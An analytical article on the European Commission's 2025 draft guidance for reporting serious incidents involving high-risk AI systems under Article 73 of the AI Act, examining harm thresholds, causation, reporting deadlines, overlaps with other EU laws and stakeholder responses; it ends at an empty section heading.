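# Responses to the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents

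## What did the Commission publish, and whom did it ask?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 73 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to tell national authorities when one of those systems leads to serious harm. On 26 September 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published draft guidance on this duty and a form for the reports, and it took comments until 7 November 2025. How much companies will have to report depends largely on what the draft says about how serious a harm must be, when an AI system counts as its cause, and how soon the report must arrive.

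### The duty to report

A system can be high-risk either because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a surgical robot (Annex I of the Act), or because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates loan applicants. An app that recommends films belongs to neither group, so its maker does not have to report any incident under Article 73.

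The duty to report falls first on the provider, the company that develops a system, or commissions it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Reports go to a market surveillance authority, the national body that can order a company to correct or withdraw a product.

Suppose a software firm sells a CV filter to a supermarket chain, and the chain's recruiters notice that it rejects nearly all the women. The chain, as deployer, must immediately tell the firm, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The firm, as provider, must report to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Article 73, as reproduced in RGPD's *Reporting of serious incidents*, then requires the firm to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The firm must inform the authorities before altering the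 filter in any way that could spoil a later inquiry into the incident's causes.

If a supermarket chain cannot reach the firm that provides its AI software, the firm's obligations pass to the chain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats the firm as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. This is a hard rule for the supermarket, which would have to report on and investigate software when it may never have seen how that software works.

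A national authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. Where the harm concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national public bodies that supervise those rights.

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

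- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- (c) a breach of duties under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define a plain "incident", but the European Commission gives misclassifications, marked drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the four harms. A near miss, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would call an "AI hazard", does not have to be reported.

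In paragraph 2 of the draft, the Commission gives four reasons for the reporting duty: reports should warn authorities early of harmful patterns, make providers and to some extent users accountable for how their systems perform, allow authorities to demand timely corrections, and let people see how high-risk systems operate, which the Commission hopes will build public trust. Early warning benefits from reports of doubtful cases, but in paragraph 25 the Commission also wants to filter out reports that no authority would need to act on. Most of the definitions in the draft determine how much is filtered out.

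### The draft and the template

The lawmakers gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance, but it issued only a draft, eight weeks late. Companies had reason to want guidance. In October 2025, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) described many terms in the definition of a serious incident as undefined or vague, and reported that industry had broadly criticised the definition for this reason.

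The European Commission's draft has 67 numbered paragraphs. Of these, 32 explain the definitions phrase by phrase, and 19 cover who must do what. Another 12 deal with overlaps between Article 73 and other laws under which companies already report incidents, for instance in cybersecurity or finance. The remaining four are background.

The draft guidance is visibly unfinished. Five paragraphs contain "[…]" in place of an example or a further criterion. Paragraph 46, on when a provider should communicate with a notified body (an outside organisation that certifies products), breaks off after "if:". Paragraph 54, on the Commission's own role, is a rough note about an alert system. Paragraph 42 has the wrong number for the EU's market surveillance regulation.

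The consultation includes a question about each of the six gaps: environmental harm, medical devices, changes to a system after an incident, cooperation with authorities, notified bodies, and deployers who cannot reach a provider. The Commission was in effect inviting others to propose the missing text, so the gaps are less careless than they look.

The draft does not cover incident reporting for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models of the kind that power chatbots. Their providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, under Article 55. The Commission has since published a separate template for these providers, as the law firm act legal noted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

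The template for high-risk systems has five sections, covering administrative details, the AI system, the incident, the provider's own analysis, and further comments. The form is meant to give authorities in different member states the same facts in the same order. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can still file, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one.

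### The consultation

The European Commission published its questions in the *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, which was open to a broader group than its title suggests. The Commission invited providers, deployers, other industry organisations, academics, independent experts, civil-society organisations and public authorities, and said the list was incomplete. Individuals could respond in a personal capacity, and organisations did not need an office in the EU. The consultation ran for six weeks, in English only, and respondents could skip anything that did not concern them.

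| Part | Questions | Subject | Room for a written answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–26 | Definitions and duties | 500 to explain a disagreement; 500 to 1,500 for further examples |
| 2 | 27 | Up to five illustrative or borderline cases | 1,000 to describe each case and 1,000 to justify it |
| 3 | 28–35 | Overlap with other reporting laws, for Annex III systems | 500 to 2,000 |
| 4 | 36–37 | Overlap with other reporting laws, for Annex I products | 1,000 to 2,000 |
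| 5 | 38 | The template | 1,000 for each section of the template |

A 500-character limit allows about eighty words, which is enough to say that an example is wrong but not to argue from case law or from experience with another reporting regime. Respondents had far more room to comment on overlapping laws, which fits the Commission's priorities. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), specifically encouraged feedback and examples only on the interplay with other regimes.

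The wording of the questions probably constrained the answers more than the character limits did. On causation, the European Commission restated its test and then asked only whether respondents agreed with its examples of indirect causation. On fundamental rights, it asked for examples of infringements that do and do not interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale", assuming that scale is the right measure. No question asked whether either test was right. Respondents who rejected one had to say so in an eighty-word comment on examples, or in question 27, where the Commission accepted cases that needed clarification beyond the draft's current scope.

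The Commission also did not ask about the time limits for reporting, which are two days for the most urgent incidents, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. Article 73 sets these limits, and guidance cannot change them. A respondent who thought two days was too short could at most argue about when the two days begin.

The Commission reserved the right to publish the contributions, but it committed only to a summary of aggregated results that would not quote respondents directly. Readers who want to know what particular organisations argued therefore depend heavily on those that chose to publish their own answers. These are bound to be an uneven sample, because trade associations, campaign groups and research institutes have policy staff and a reason to make their views public, while a hospital that answered a few questions about its triage software has little reason to put its answers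 on a website. Published responses are good evidence of which arguments the Commission heard, but they don't reliably show how many respondents shared them.

### The law and the guidance in December 2026

The Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies and authorities in every member state. The guidance gives the Commission's interpretation of the Act. If a provider and an authority disagree about whether an incident was reportable, a court decides, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say. The courts may reject the Commission's interpretation. The guidance still matters a great deal in practice, because without it each national authority would have to interpret the Act's vague terms for itself.

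In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Commission's announcement page still offered only the draft and the template. No final version had come to light by early December 2026, though one may exist. For now, the September 2025 draft is the best available statement of how the Commission understands the reporting duty.

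Since the draft guidance was published, the European Parliament and Council have amended the Act it is based on, adopting the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in July 2026. According to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an overview from another law firm, Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems would have begun to apply. The lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so they postponed those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

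The European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but left Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, unchanged. The duty to report has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, and until those rules apply it is hard to name a system that Article 73 could cover. CV filters, for example, are already on the Annex III list, but the list has legal effect only through Article 6, which is postponed except for one paragraph about guidelines. So the duty seems to be in force but to have almost nothing to apply to before December 2027. The deployer's duty to alert the provider is in Section 3, so it is postponed as well.

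The wait could be much longer for products already on sale. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that a single unit on the market before that date is enough to qualify for this exemption. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a CV filter in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same version for years without taking on the new obligations. Systems for public authorities are an exception, with a deadline of 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's research service expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. That looks optimistic for incident reports, because many of the systems in use that year will be older ones, and an early-warning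 scheme that leaves them out will miss a good part of what it is supposed to detect.

Two further amendments have already made the draft out of date. Paragraph 66 lists machinery among the products that fall under Article 73. The European Parliament and Council have since moved machinery to the part of Annex I where that article does not apply. They have also told the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

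The second change is that some providers of high-risk systems will report to the AI Office under the new Article 75(1a). Throughout the draft, they report to national authorities. The main case is a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, though lawmakers exempted several fields, including critical infrastructure and Annex I products. High-risk systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines also come under the AI Office. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. The harm may have occurred in a different country, and Article 75(1a) does not require anyone to tell that country's authority.

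## How grave must a harm be before it is reported?

Most of the harms in Article 3(49) count only if they are "serious", a word that the Act does not define. The European Commission tries to define it in paragraphs 15 to 30 of the draft, largely by borrowing from older laws. The resulting thresholds are uneven, since they make a broken wrist reportable but may exclude a two-day blackout.

### Health and infrastructure

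The Commission considers harm to health serious if it threatens life, puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer, or impairs part of the body or its functioning, even temporarily. It also lists chronic disease, foetal distress, birth defects and any psychological illness that stops a person from carrying on significant activities of daily life. Treatment counts too if its purpose is to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment. This threshold is low enough that if an AI system controlling a lift's doors breaks a passenger's wrist, the provider must report it as a serious incident.

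The Commission adapted this list from EU guidance on medical devices. A hospital can easily apply the list because it knows whom it admitted, but a supplier of lift software may never hear about an injured wrist. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) contains a related criticism of the Act, that "serious harm to a person's health" assumes a measurable threshold that developers do not have. The Commission's list would give them a threshold, but not the medical information they need to apply it.

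In a footnote, the Commission adds that seriousness should generally depend on the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. These criteria suit property damage better than personal injury. It is unclear whether a provider could rely on the footnote to avoid reporting a single listed injury that was cheap to treat.

The threshold for critical infrastructure is much higher, because the Act requires a disruption to be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples of serious disruption range from an imminent threat to life to "disruption in social and economic activities", which is broad enough that it could include a bad traffic jam. Its examples of irreversible disruption are far stricter and include a power substation that would take years to replace, patient records that nobody can reliably restore, contaminated soil and a lost satellite.

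Suppose load-shedding software, which decides who loses power when a grid runs short, wrongly cuts off a city for two days. Shops close, trains stop and hospitals run on generators. Because the power comes back, the disruption is serious but reversible and falls outside the definition. If someone dies because a home ventilator stops, the death is a serious incident in its own right. Under paragraph 22, a provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent should still file an initial report.

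### Property and the environment

The Commission proposes a numerical threshold only for harm to property. Under paragraph 27, damage is serious if it leaves the property unfit for its intended use. The damage, repair cost or loss of value should "in any case" also exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a machine bought for €200,000, the threshold is €10,000. The table applies both conditions to invented cases.

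| Property and purchase price | 5% of the price | Damage | Still fit for use? | Serious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, €200,000 | €10,000 | €12,000 | No | Yes |
| Machine, €200,000 | €10,000 | €6,000 | No | No |
| Machine, €200,000 | €10,000 | €60,000 | Yes | No |
| Phone, €600 | €30 | €600 | No | Yes |
| Factory, €200 million | €10 million | €9 million | No | No |

Because the minimum is a percentage, with no fixed sum in euros, a smashed phone counts as serious harm to property, while €9 million of damage that shuts a factory does not. The Commission also lists other factors: cultural or historical significance, the effect on people's livelihoods, permanence, and knock-on damage. An authority might use these to argue that closing the factory is serious because a town depends on it. But the words "in any case" suggest that no other factor can override the 5% minimum. The rule is also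 hard to apply to heritage, since a medieval church has no purchase price.

For environmental harm, the Commission refers to two directives. The Environmental Liability Directive concerns damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. The Environmental Crime Directive covers widespread damage that is irreversible or long-lasting, and the Commission takes four factors from it: the earlier condition of the site, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. Yet paragraph 30 gives "contamination of environmental resources" as an example of serious harm without qualification, which would include a litre of spilled diesel. A provider will therefore report a great deal if it relies on that example, but almost nothing if it relies on the Environmental Crime Directive.

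### Fundamental rights "on a large scale"

Point (c) of the definition omits the word "serious" and covers any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The Commission acknowledges this in paragraph 24, but argues that the phrase should be read narrowly because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. It concludes that providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", referring to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

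This argument is close to circular. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" to include infringements under point (c), and the Commission uses the word "serious" in that term to narrow its definition. Even if an infringement does have to be serious, that doesn't mean it has to affect many people. The OECD, whose framework the Commission wants to follow where possible, requires a "serious violation of human rights" or a serious breach of the law for a serious AI incident, but sets no condition of scale. If the police jailed a man for a week because a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect, this would gravely interfere with his liberty, but under the Commission's test the provider would not have to report it.

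The Commission does have a good reason to want some filter. Data protection is a Charter right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exists to protect it. On a literal reading of point (c), every GDPR infringement that an AI system leads to could therefore count as a serious incident, even keeping a job applicant's CV a week too long, which hardly anyone would want reported. A test of "significant *or* large-scale" interference would exclude the CV case but still cover the wrongful arrest.

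The Commission gives three examples of infringements that are reportable because of their large scale: a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with certain names or addresses, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from some ethnic backgrounds. All three are patterns, but none includes a number of people, a share of decisions or a period of time. It is therefore unclear whether a filter that rejects every woman at a firm with twelve applicants would qualify.

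In its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents wholesale banks, brokers and investors, accepted the Commission's infrastructure examples but rejected those on fundamental rights. It complained that paragraph 26 requires a large scale while "elsewhere the scope seems to include single incidents". It asked for objective criteria modelled on the 5% rule for property.

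AFME did not identify the single incidents, but paragraph 13 contains one, in which a credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, so that "a loan is denied". Because one refused loan causes no death, infrastructure disruption or property damage, it can be a serious incident only under point (c), and there it fails the large-scale test. AFME's complaint is therefore fair. The Commission could reply that paragraph 13 is about causation and that readers should add the condition of scale themselves, but the paragraph presents the loan as an example of how a system can indirectly cause the Act's serious harms.

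The form's character limit may be why AFME proposed no figure of its own. The limit was also too tight for the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, so Pandit (2025) published an expanded version of the lab's answers in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*.

AFME also asked whether the condition of scale applies to deployers, which may matter more than the missing number. Suppose 300 employers use the same CV filter and each notices ten suspicious rejections. That makes 3,000 in total, but no single employer has a large-scale problem. If each employer must find a large-scale problem before it alerts the provider, the provider may never learn about these rejections.

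Other laws show what objective criteria could look like. *Designing escalation criteria* recommends the approach of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT failures in finance, which has separate thresholds for different aspects of an incident:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- two or more member states affected;
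- a financial impact above €100,000.

The paper contrasts these with SB 53, a Californian AI law with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyber breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both thresholds. Combining a percentage with an absolute number, as DORA does, would also solve the problem of the phone and the factory.

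A numerical threshold for scale is feasible because a provider can count the people affected. It is harder to measure how severely a decision interferes with someone's rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission, in its impact assessment for the Act, considered effects on fundamental rights impossible to quantify, at least in money. The paper points instead to ordinal scales, which would rank interferences from light to grave without putting a price on them. With such a scale, the Commission could require fewer victims for a report as the gravity rises, down to one for a wrongful imprisonment.

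Even with numerical thresholds, infringements would be hard to recognise in practice. As *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* points out, somebody first has to identify all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each of them, and work out which signs of infringement developers can observe in their data. The provider of a CV filter, for example, may not know which applicants are women, and so may be unable to tell whether the filter discriminates against them.

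### Too many reports or too few

Companies' main argument for high thresholds is that trivial reports would bury the important ones. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, made this argument in BSA's *EU* (2025), a statement from the last day of the consultation. BSA policy manager Hadrien Valembois warned that if organisations had to report "every time an AI model hiccups", the system would become noisy, costly and worse at spotting serious incidents. BSA wanted the reporting duty to focus on harms that materially affect health or safety, disrupt critical infrastructure or "seriously infringe fundamental rights".

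The Commission did not propose that companies report minor faults that harm nobody. BSA's argument works better against the health list, which includes temporary impairments, and against a literal reading of point (c). Needless reports would burden both companies and the authorities that have to deal with each one. But BSA's wording on fundamental rights is broader than the Commission's. "Seriously infringe" would cover the case of the man whom the police wrongly jailed, so even an industry group that wanted a narrow duty did not, in this statement, ask that only large-scale infringements be reported.

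The case for a wider duty rests on the Commission's own aim of early warning. Discrimination by software tends to look like bad luck until someone collects the individual cases. A rejected applicant does not see the other applications, and an employer sees only those it receives. If providers may wait to report until the harm is widespread, authorities will learn of a pattern only after it has harmed many people. Too much reporting is also easier to correct than too little. The Commission could raise the threshold after a year of trivial reports, but it could not count the incidents that companies had left out.

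### One incident, several laws

Article 73(9) is meant to limit duplication with other EU reporting laws. If providers of Annex III systems already have an equivalent reporting duty, they have to report only fundamental-rights incidents under the Act, not deaths, injuries, or damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. The Act does not define "equivalent". The Commission gives no general test in the draft, but it treats some laws as equivalent and postpones a decision on others. In its questionnaire, it asked whether each law was always, sometimes or never equivalent.

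| Law | What organisations must report under it | Equivalent, according to the draft? | AFME's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) | Significant disruption of essential services | Yes | None |
| NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity | Significant incidents at essential and important entities | Yes in paragraph 60, undecided in paragraph 64 | None |
| DORA | Major IT incidents at financial firms | Yes | Always |
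| GDPR, Article 33 | Breaches of personal data | Undecided | Always |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in digital products | Undecided | Always |

The Commission promised to explain the overlap with the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act "at a later point". Manufacturers have had to report under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

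Because CER and NIS2 apply to electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, the Commission concludes that providers of high-risk systems in these sectors must report only violations of fundamental rights. The load-shedding software that blacked out a city would then be exempt, even if the blackout caused permanent damage or deaths. The utility would still report the outage under CER. But Article 73(9) makes this exemption depend on whether the *provider* has an equivalent duty, and a software firm that sells to utilities may have none. On the Commission's reading, the firm would still not have to report the blackout, although it may have sold the same software to ten other cities, and the authority that could order a correction may never learn of the fault.

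Discrimination is the main harm that remains reportable for these systems. The Commission's examples include load-shedding software that systematically cuts power to poor districts and a loan model that uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Paragraph 26 limits fundamental-rights reports to large-scale cases, so a bank covered by DORA would have to report under Article 73 only if the interference with rights was large-scale. This helps explain why AFME wanted "large scale" defined.

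AFME also asked the Commission to correct paragraph 61, in which AI systems for credit scoring and insurance pricing are mistakenly "considered financial entities". It suggested calling them "ICT systems deployed by financial entities". That would make the sentence clear, but it would also extend the exemption to software that a bank buys from a provider, which may have no duty under DORA.

Article 73(10) contains a similar exemption for medical devices. If software misreads a scan and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under medical-device law. The Commission left the space for an example of a fundamental-rights report blank, but one might be due if, say, a skin-cancer detector regularly failed on dark skin. Because of the exemption, the list of health harms in paragraph 15 applies to almost everything except medical devices, although it comes from medical-device guidance.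 Paragraph 13 illustrates indirect harm with a misread scan and the refused loan, but a provider who followed either example would probably file a report that the rest of the draft does not require. Makers of lifts and toys have no such exemption and may have to report the same injury twice.

AFME's most ambitious request was a "report once" principle that would also exempt violations of fundamental rights "which are covered by GDPR". The Commission could not grant this through guidance, because Article 73(9) expressly keeps fundamental-rights incidents reportable. The exemption would also leave some violations unreported. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a notice when a breach of security leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access, but a biased system can discriminate against applicants without any breach of security.

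In one of AFME's examples, an update to a general-purpose model introduces a bias into a recruitment system, which then repeatedly rejects candidates from one group. No data has leaked or gone missing, so no data-breach notice is due. AFME argued correctly that this case overlaps with employment law, but laws against discrimination mainly give rejected candidates a claim and do not generally require employers to report themselves. In AFME's other example, faulty data streams leave a credit-scoring system with incomplete information about clients from one area, and it misjudges their risk. If a security failure corrupted the data, the bank might have to notify the data protection authority. The notice would cover the kind of breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the remedy. The bank would not have to compare refusal rates between areas,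 which is how an authority would detect the discrimination.

AFME's suggestions for the reporting template are more promising. It asked for fields on sensitive personal data, on whether the system made decisions automatically, and on any earlier data-protection assessment, and for a reference number linking the report to a GDPR notice. It also wanted a secure way to attach logs and details of model versions, and it proposed that any future EU reporting hub accept reports under the AI Act. A company could then submit the shared facts once and add the evidence of discrimination for the authorities that need it.

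## When did the AI cause the harm, and how fast must it be reported?

Providers must report a serious harm only if an incident or malfunction of the AI system led to it. The European Commission's questionnaire restates Article 73(2), which requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a link between the system and the serious incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. When a provider must report therefore depends on how sure it has to be of the link and on what counts as becoming aware.

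### The but-for test

In paragraph 13 of the draft, the European Commission adopts a but-for test: an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The words "concrete form" matter when the victim was already in danger. Suppose a man with terminal cancer has a heart attack, and software that ranks emergency calls places him too low. He dies that night, but a prompt ambulance would have given him several more months. The software caused his death in its concrete form, even though the cancer would eventually have killed him.

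An incident also counts if it is only "likely to be causal", which the Commission explains as meaning that without it the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". This wording combines two standards. "More probable than not" means a chance above 50%, while "reasonably likely" could mean less. A provider that sees a 40% chance that its software caused a death might therefore have to report it under the lower standard but not under the higher one. The Act itself uses the phrase "reasonable likelihood", which better supports the lower standard.

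Causation can also be indirect, and the Commission gives four examples. The last column of the table shows how the rest of the draft would apply to them.

| The system's error | What a person or organisation then does | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads a medical image | A doctor makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision, which harms the patient | Not if the system is a medical device |
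| It wrongly rates a patient as low-risk | A doctor misses a condition that was easy to find | Not if the system is a medical device |
| It wrongly flags someone as unreliable | A lender refuses a loan | Not as a single case |
| It discards qualified candidates because of gender or ethnicity | An employer considers only those who passed | Yes, if on a large scale |

The Commission is right to include harm that occurs through a human decision. Many high-risk systems only advise, and without this rule a company could avoid the duty to report by having an employee sign off on every output. But the Commission's examples are easy because it specifies in each what would have happened without the error. In the second, the doctor would "easily" have found the condition. Real providers seldom know this. If a lender would have refused the loan anyway because the applicant had no income, the wrong flag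 made no difference, but the provider can learn this only from the lender.

A misjudged call should count as an incident or malfunction even if the system is as accurate overall as its provider stated. The Commission lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions and makes no allowance for an expected error rate. A provider might also argue that software with a documented accuracy of 97% is working as promised when it misjudges three calls in a hundred. This argument has some support, because the Commission defines a malfunction partly by the performance that the provider has stated.

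### Mistakes by users

Paragraph 14 narrows the test for causation. The European Commission would treat a system as having caused an incident only where people use it for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The paragraph excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The definition in Article 3(49) contains no such exception.

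Some exception for user error makes sense. If a dispatcher types the wrong address and the ambulance drives to another town, the firm that supplied the ranking software may have nothing to correct. But most user errors can be foreseen with some thought. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to help the people who oversee a high-risk system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Lawmakers therefore expected that a dispatcher might accept a wrong ranking without checking it, and the provider should still have to report an incident caused that way.

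Medical-device law deals with this better. Its definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer. If two buttons look alike and a nurse presses the wrong one, the manufacturer cannot simply blame the nurse. The Commission took its list of health harms from medical-device law but did not adopt this rule.

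The provider also has to judge whether the user or its own product was at fault before anyone else has examined the evidence. If a user clicks the wrong button because a screen is confusing, the provider could treat the mistake as unexpected and not report it. By the tenth such mistake, the error is plainly foreseeable, but the authorities would not know about the first nine. It would be safer to require a report whenever the cause is in doubt and let the authority close the case if the user turns out to be at fault.

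### Would a number help?

AFME disagreed with the Commission's examples of indirect causation and wanted no further examples. It found the combination of "likely to be causal" and "indirect causality" confusing "without quantitative criteria". It asked for clarification but did not suggest a number.

A calculation supports the complaint. Suppose a provider thinks it 70% likely that its software misjudged an emergency call and, if it did, 60% likely that the dispatcher would otherwise have sent an ambulance in time. Each step is more probable than not, but the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The provider must report if the standard applies to each step separately, but not if it applies to the whole chain. The Commission does not specify which it means, and the gap between the two readings grows with every further step.

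The Commission could settle that point in a sentence and set a percentage as well. Measuring the percentage is harder. Suppose that, of 100 callers with a certain heart condition, 20 die if the ambulance comes at once and 50 die if it comes half an hour late. If delay never saves anyone, then 20 of the 50 deaths after a late ambulance would have happened anyway and 30 would not. The chance that the delay caused any one of these deaths is 30 in 50, or 60%. If 30 callers died even with a prompt ambulance, the chance would be only 20 in 50, or 40%. In general, delay is the more probable cause only if it more than doubles the death rate. (A strict reading of "concrete form" would raise these figures, because some of those who would have died anyway would have lived a little longer.)

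Researchers may have such rates for heart attacks, but a provider will rarely have them for a specific case, and in the first days it may not even know what the caller died of. Statistics are more useful for showing harm to a group. If a CV filter passes 30% of men and 10% of equally qualified women, it has clearly kept many women from getting an interview, even though nobody can tell which ones.

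For individual harms, the Commission would do better to say which facts are enough for a first report. It could presume a reasonable likelihood of a causal link where the system's output was wrong, somebody acted on it, and the harm was of a kind that such an error tends to produce. An emergency service could check this in an afternoon. Some reports would turn out to be mistaken, and BSA would presumably object to these, though its public statement did not mention causation. But BSA said that it "fully" supported early warning, which authorities cannot have if providers must first prove the cause.

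### The deadlines

The Act sets the time limits for reports to authorities. The 24-hour limits are the European Commission's own interpretation, so it could still change them.

| Who must act | What they must do | Latest time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Report a serious incident in general | 15 days after becoming aware | Article 73(2) |
| Provider | Report a death | 10 days after becoming aware | Article 73(4) |
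| Provider | Report a widespread infringement | 2 days after becoming aware | Article 73(3) |
| Provider | Report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware | Article 73(3) |
| Deployer | Tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | 24 hours after identifying the incident | Draft, paragraph 47 |
| Provider | Answer a deployer, or its duties pass to the deployer | 24 hours | Draft, paragraph 48 |
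| Provider | Respond to authorities during an investigation | 24 hours | Draft, paragraph 45 |

The limits in days are maximums. A provider must report immediately once it has the necessary evidence of a causal link, and for a death, Article 73(4) requires a report as soon as the provider suspects such a link. In paragraph 38, the Commission omits this trigger and mentions only "immediately" and the number of days. A company that relied on the guidance alone could easily conclude that it always has 15 days.

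The start of the 15-day limit is also unclear. The limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of a "serious incident", which is defined as one that has led to a listed harm. On a strict reading, a provider is not aware of a serious incident until it knows that its system caused the harm. The 15 days would then start only once the provider already had to report immediately, and it could delay both the limit and that duty by investigating slowly. The limit makes more sense if it runs from the day the provider learns of the harm and of its system's possible part in it, and the Commission should say that it does.

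How soon a provider learns of a harm depends on what it monitors. Under Recital 155 of the Act, as reproduced by SpringLex, all providers of high-risk systems should keep monitoring those systems after sale, but they are not expected to collect sensitive operational data from law-enforcement authorities. A firm whose facial recognition software leads the police to the wrong man may therefore learn of the mistake late or never.

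The two-day reporting limit for widespread infringements could surprise companies. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. In paragraph 32, the European Commission applies the limit only if the breach is also a serious incident. Suppose a CV filter rejects women in three countries. The provider may have no duty to report while the bias looks local, because the Commission wants only large-scale infringements reported. Once the provider sees that the bias is international, it may have only two days to report it.

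Neither the Act nor the draft sets a deadline for the full report when a provider's first report is incomplete. NIS2, by contrast, requires organisations to give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification, as the Commission notes in paragraph 60.

### A misjudged emergency call

Suppose an ambulance service uses AI software to rank emergency calls, a use that Annex III lists as high-risk. The software is not a medical device, and its provider has no equivalent reporting duty under another law. The provider first sold it in January 2028, after the postponed rules for Annex III systems began to apply.

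In late February, a woman calls with chest pain. The software downgrades her call from urgent to routine, the ambulance arrives 50 minutes later, and she dies. Staff reviewing the call identify the incident on 1 March, and the provider learns of it on 2 March. Leaving weekends aside, the latest dates for a report are as follows:

| Outcome | Who reports | Aware since | Limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
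| The caller dies | Provider | 2 March | 10 days | 12 March |
| The caller survives with a serious injury | Provider | 2 March | 15 days | 17 March |
| The caller dies and the provider cannot be reached | Ambulance service | 1 March | 10 days | 11 March |

The last date is the least certain. Under Article 73, the reporting deadline runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This most naturally means that the deployer's own knowledge counts once it has taken over the provider's duties.

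Even in the first case, the provider should not wait until 12 March. Anyone reading the ambulance service's message on 2 March would almost certainly suspect a link, so the provider should probably report that day. It could give the time of the call, the software version and the ranking, and add the cause of death once a doctor has established it. If it waited until 12 March, the authority would have until 19 March to act on the report, and the software might keep ranking calls in the meantime.

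Now suppose that nobody had died. Over the winter the software downgraded forty callers with chest pain, and each time an experienced dispatcher noticed and sent an ambulance anyway. No harm has occurred, so nobody has to report anything. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* criticises triggers of this kind, which wait for confirmed harm. The paper would justify earlier escalation where three conditions hold:

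- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single organisation can see both the risk and the resulting harm.

The forty calls arguably meet all three, since a less experienced dispatcher could handle the next one, and the information is split between the provider, which sees the rankings, and the ambulance service, which sees the patients. The paper cites the World Health Organization's rules on infectious disease, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The Commission cannot use guidance to make reporting near misses mandatory, because the Act's definition requires harm, but it could invite providers to report them voluntarily.

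### The deployer's 24 hours

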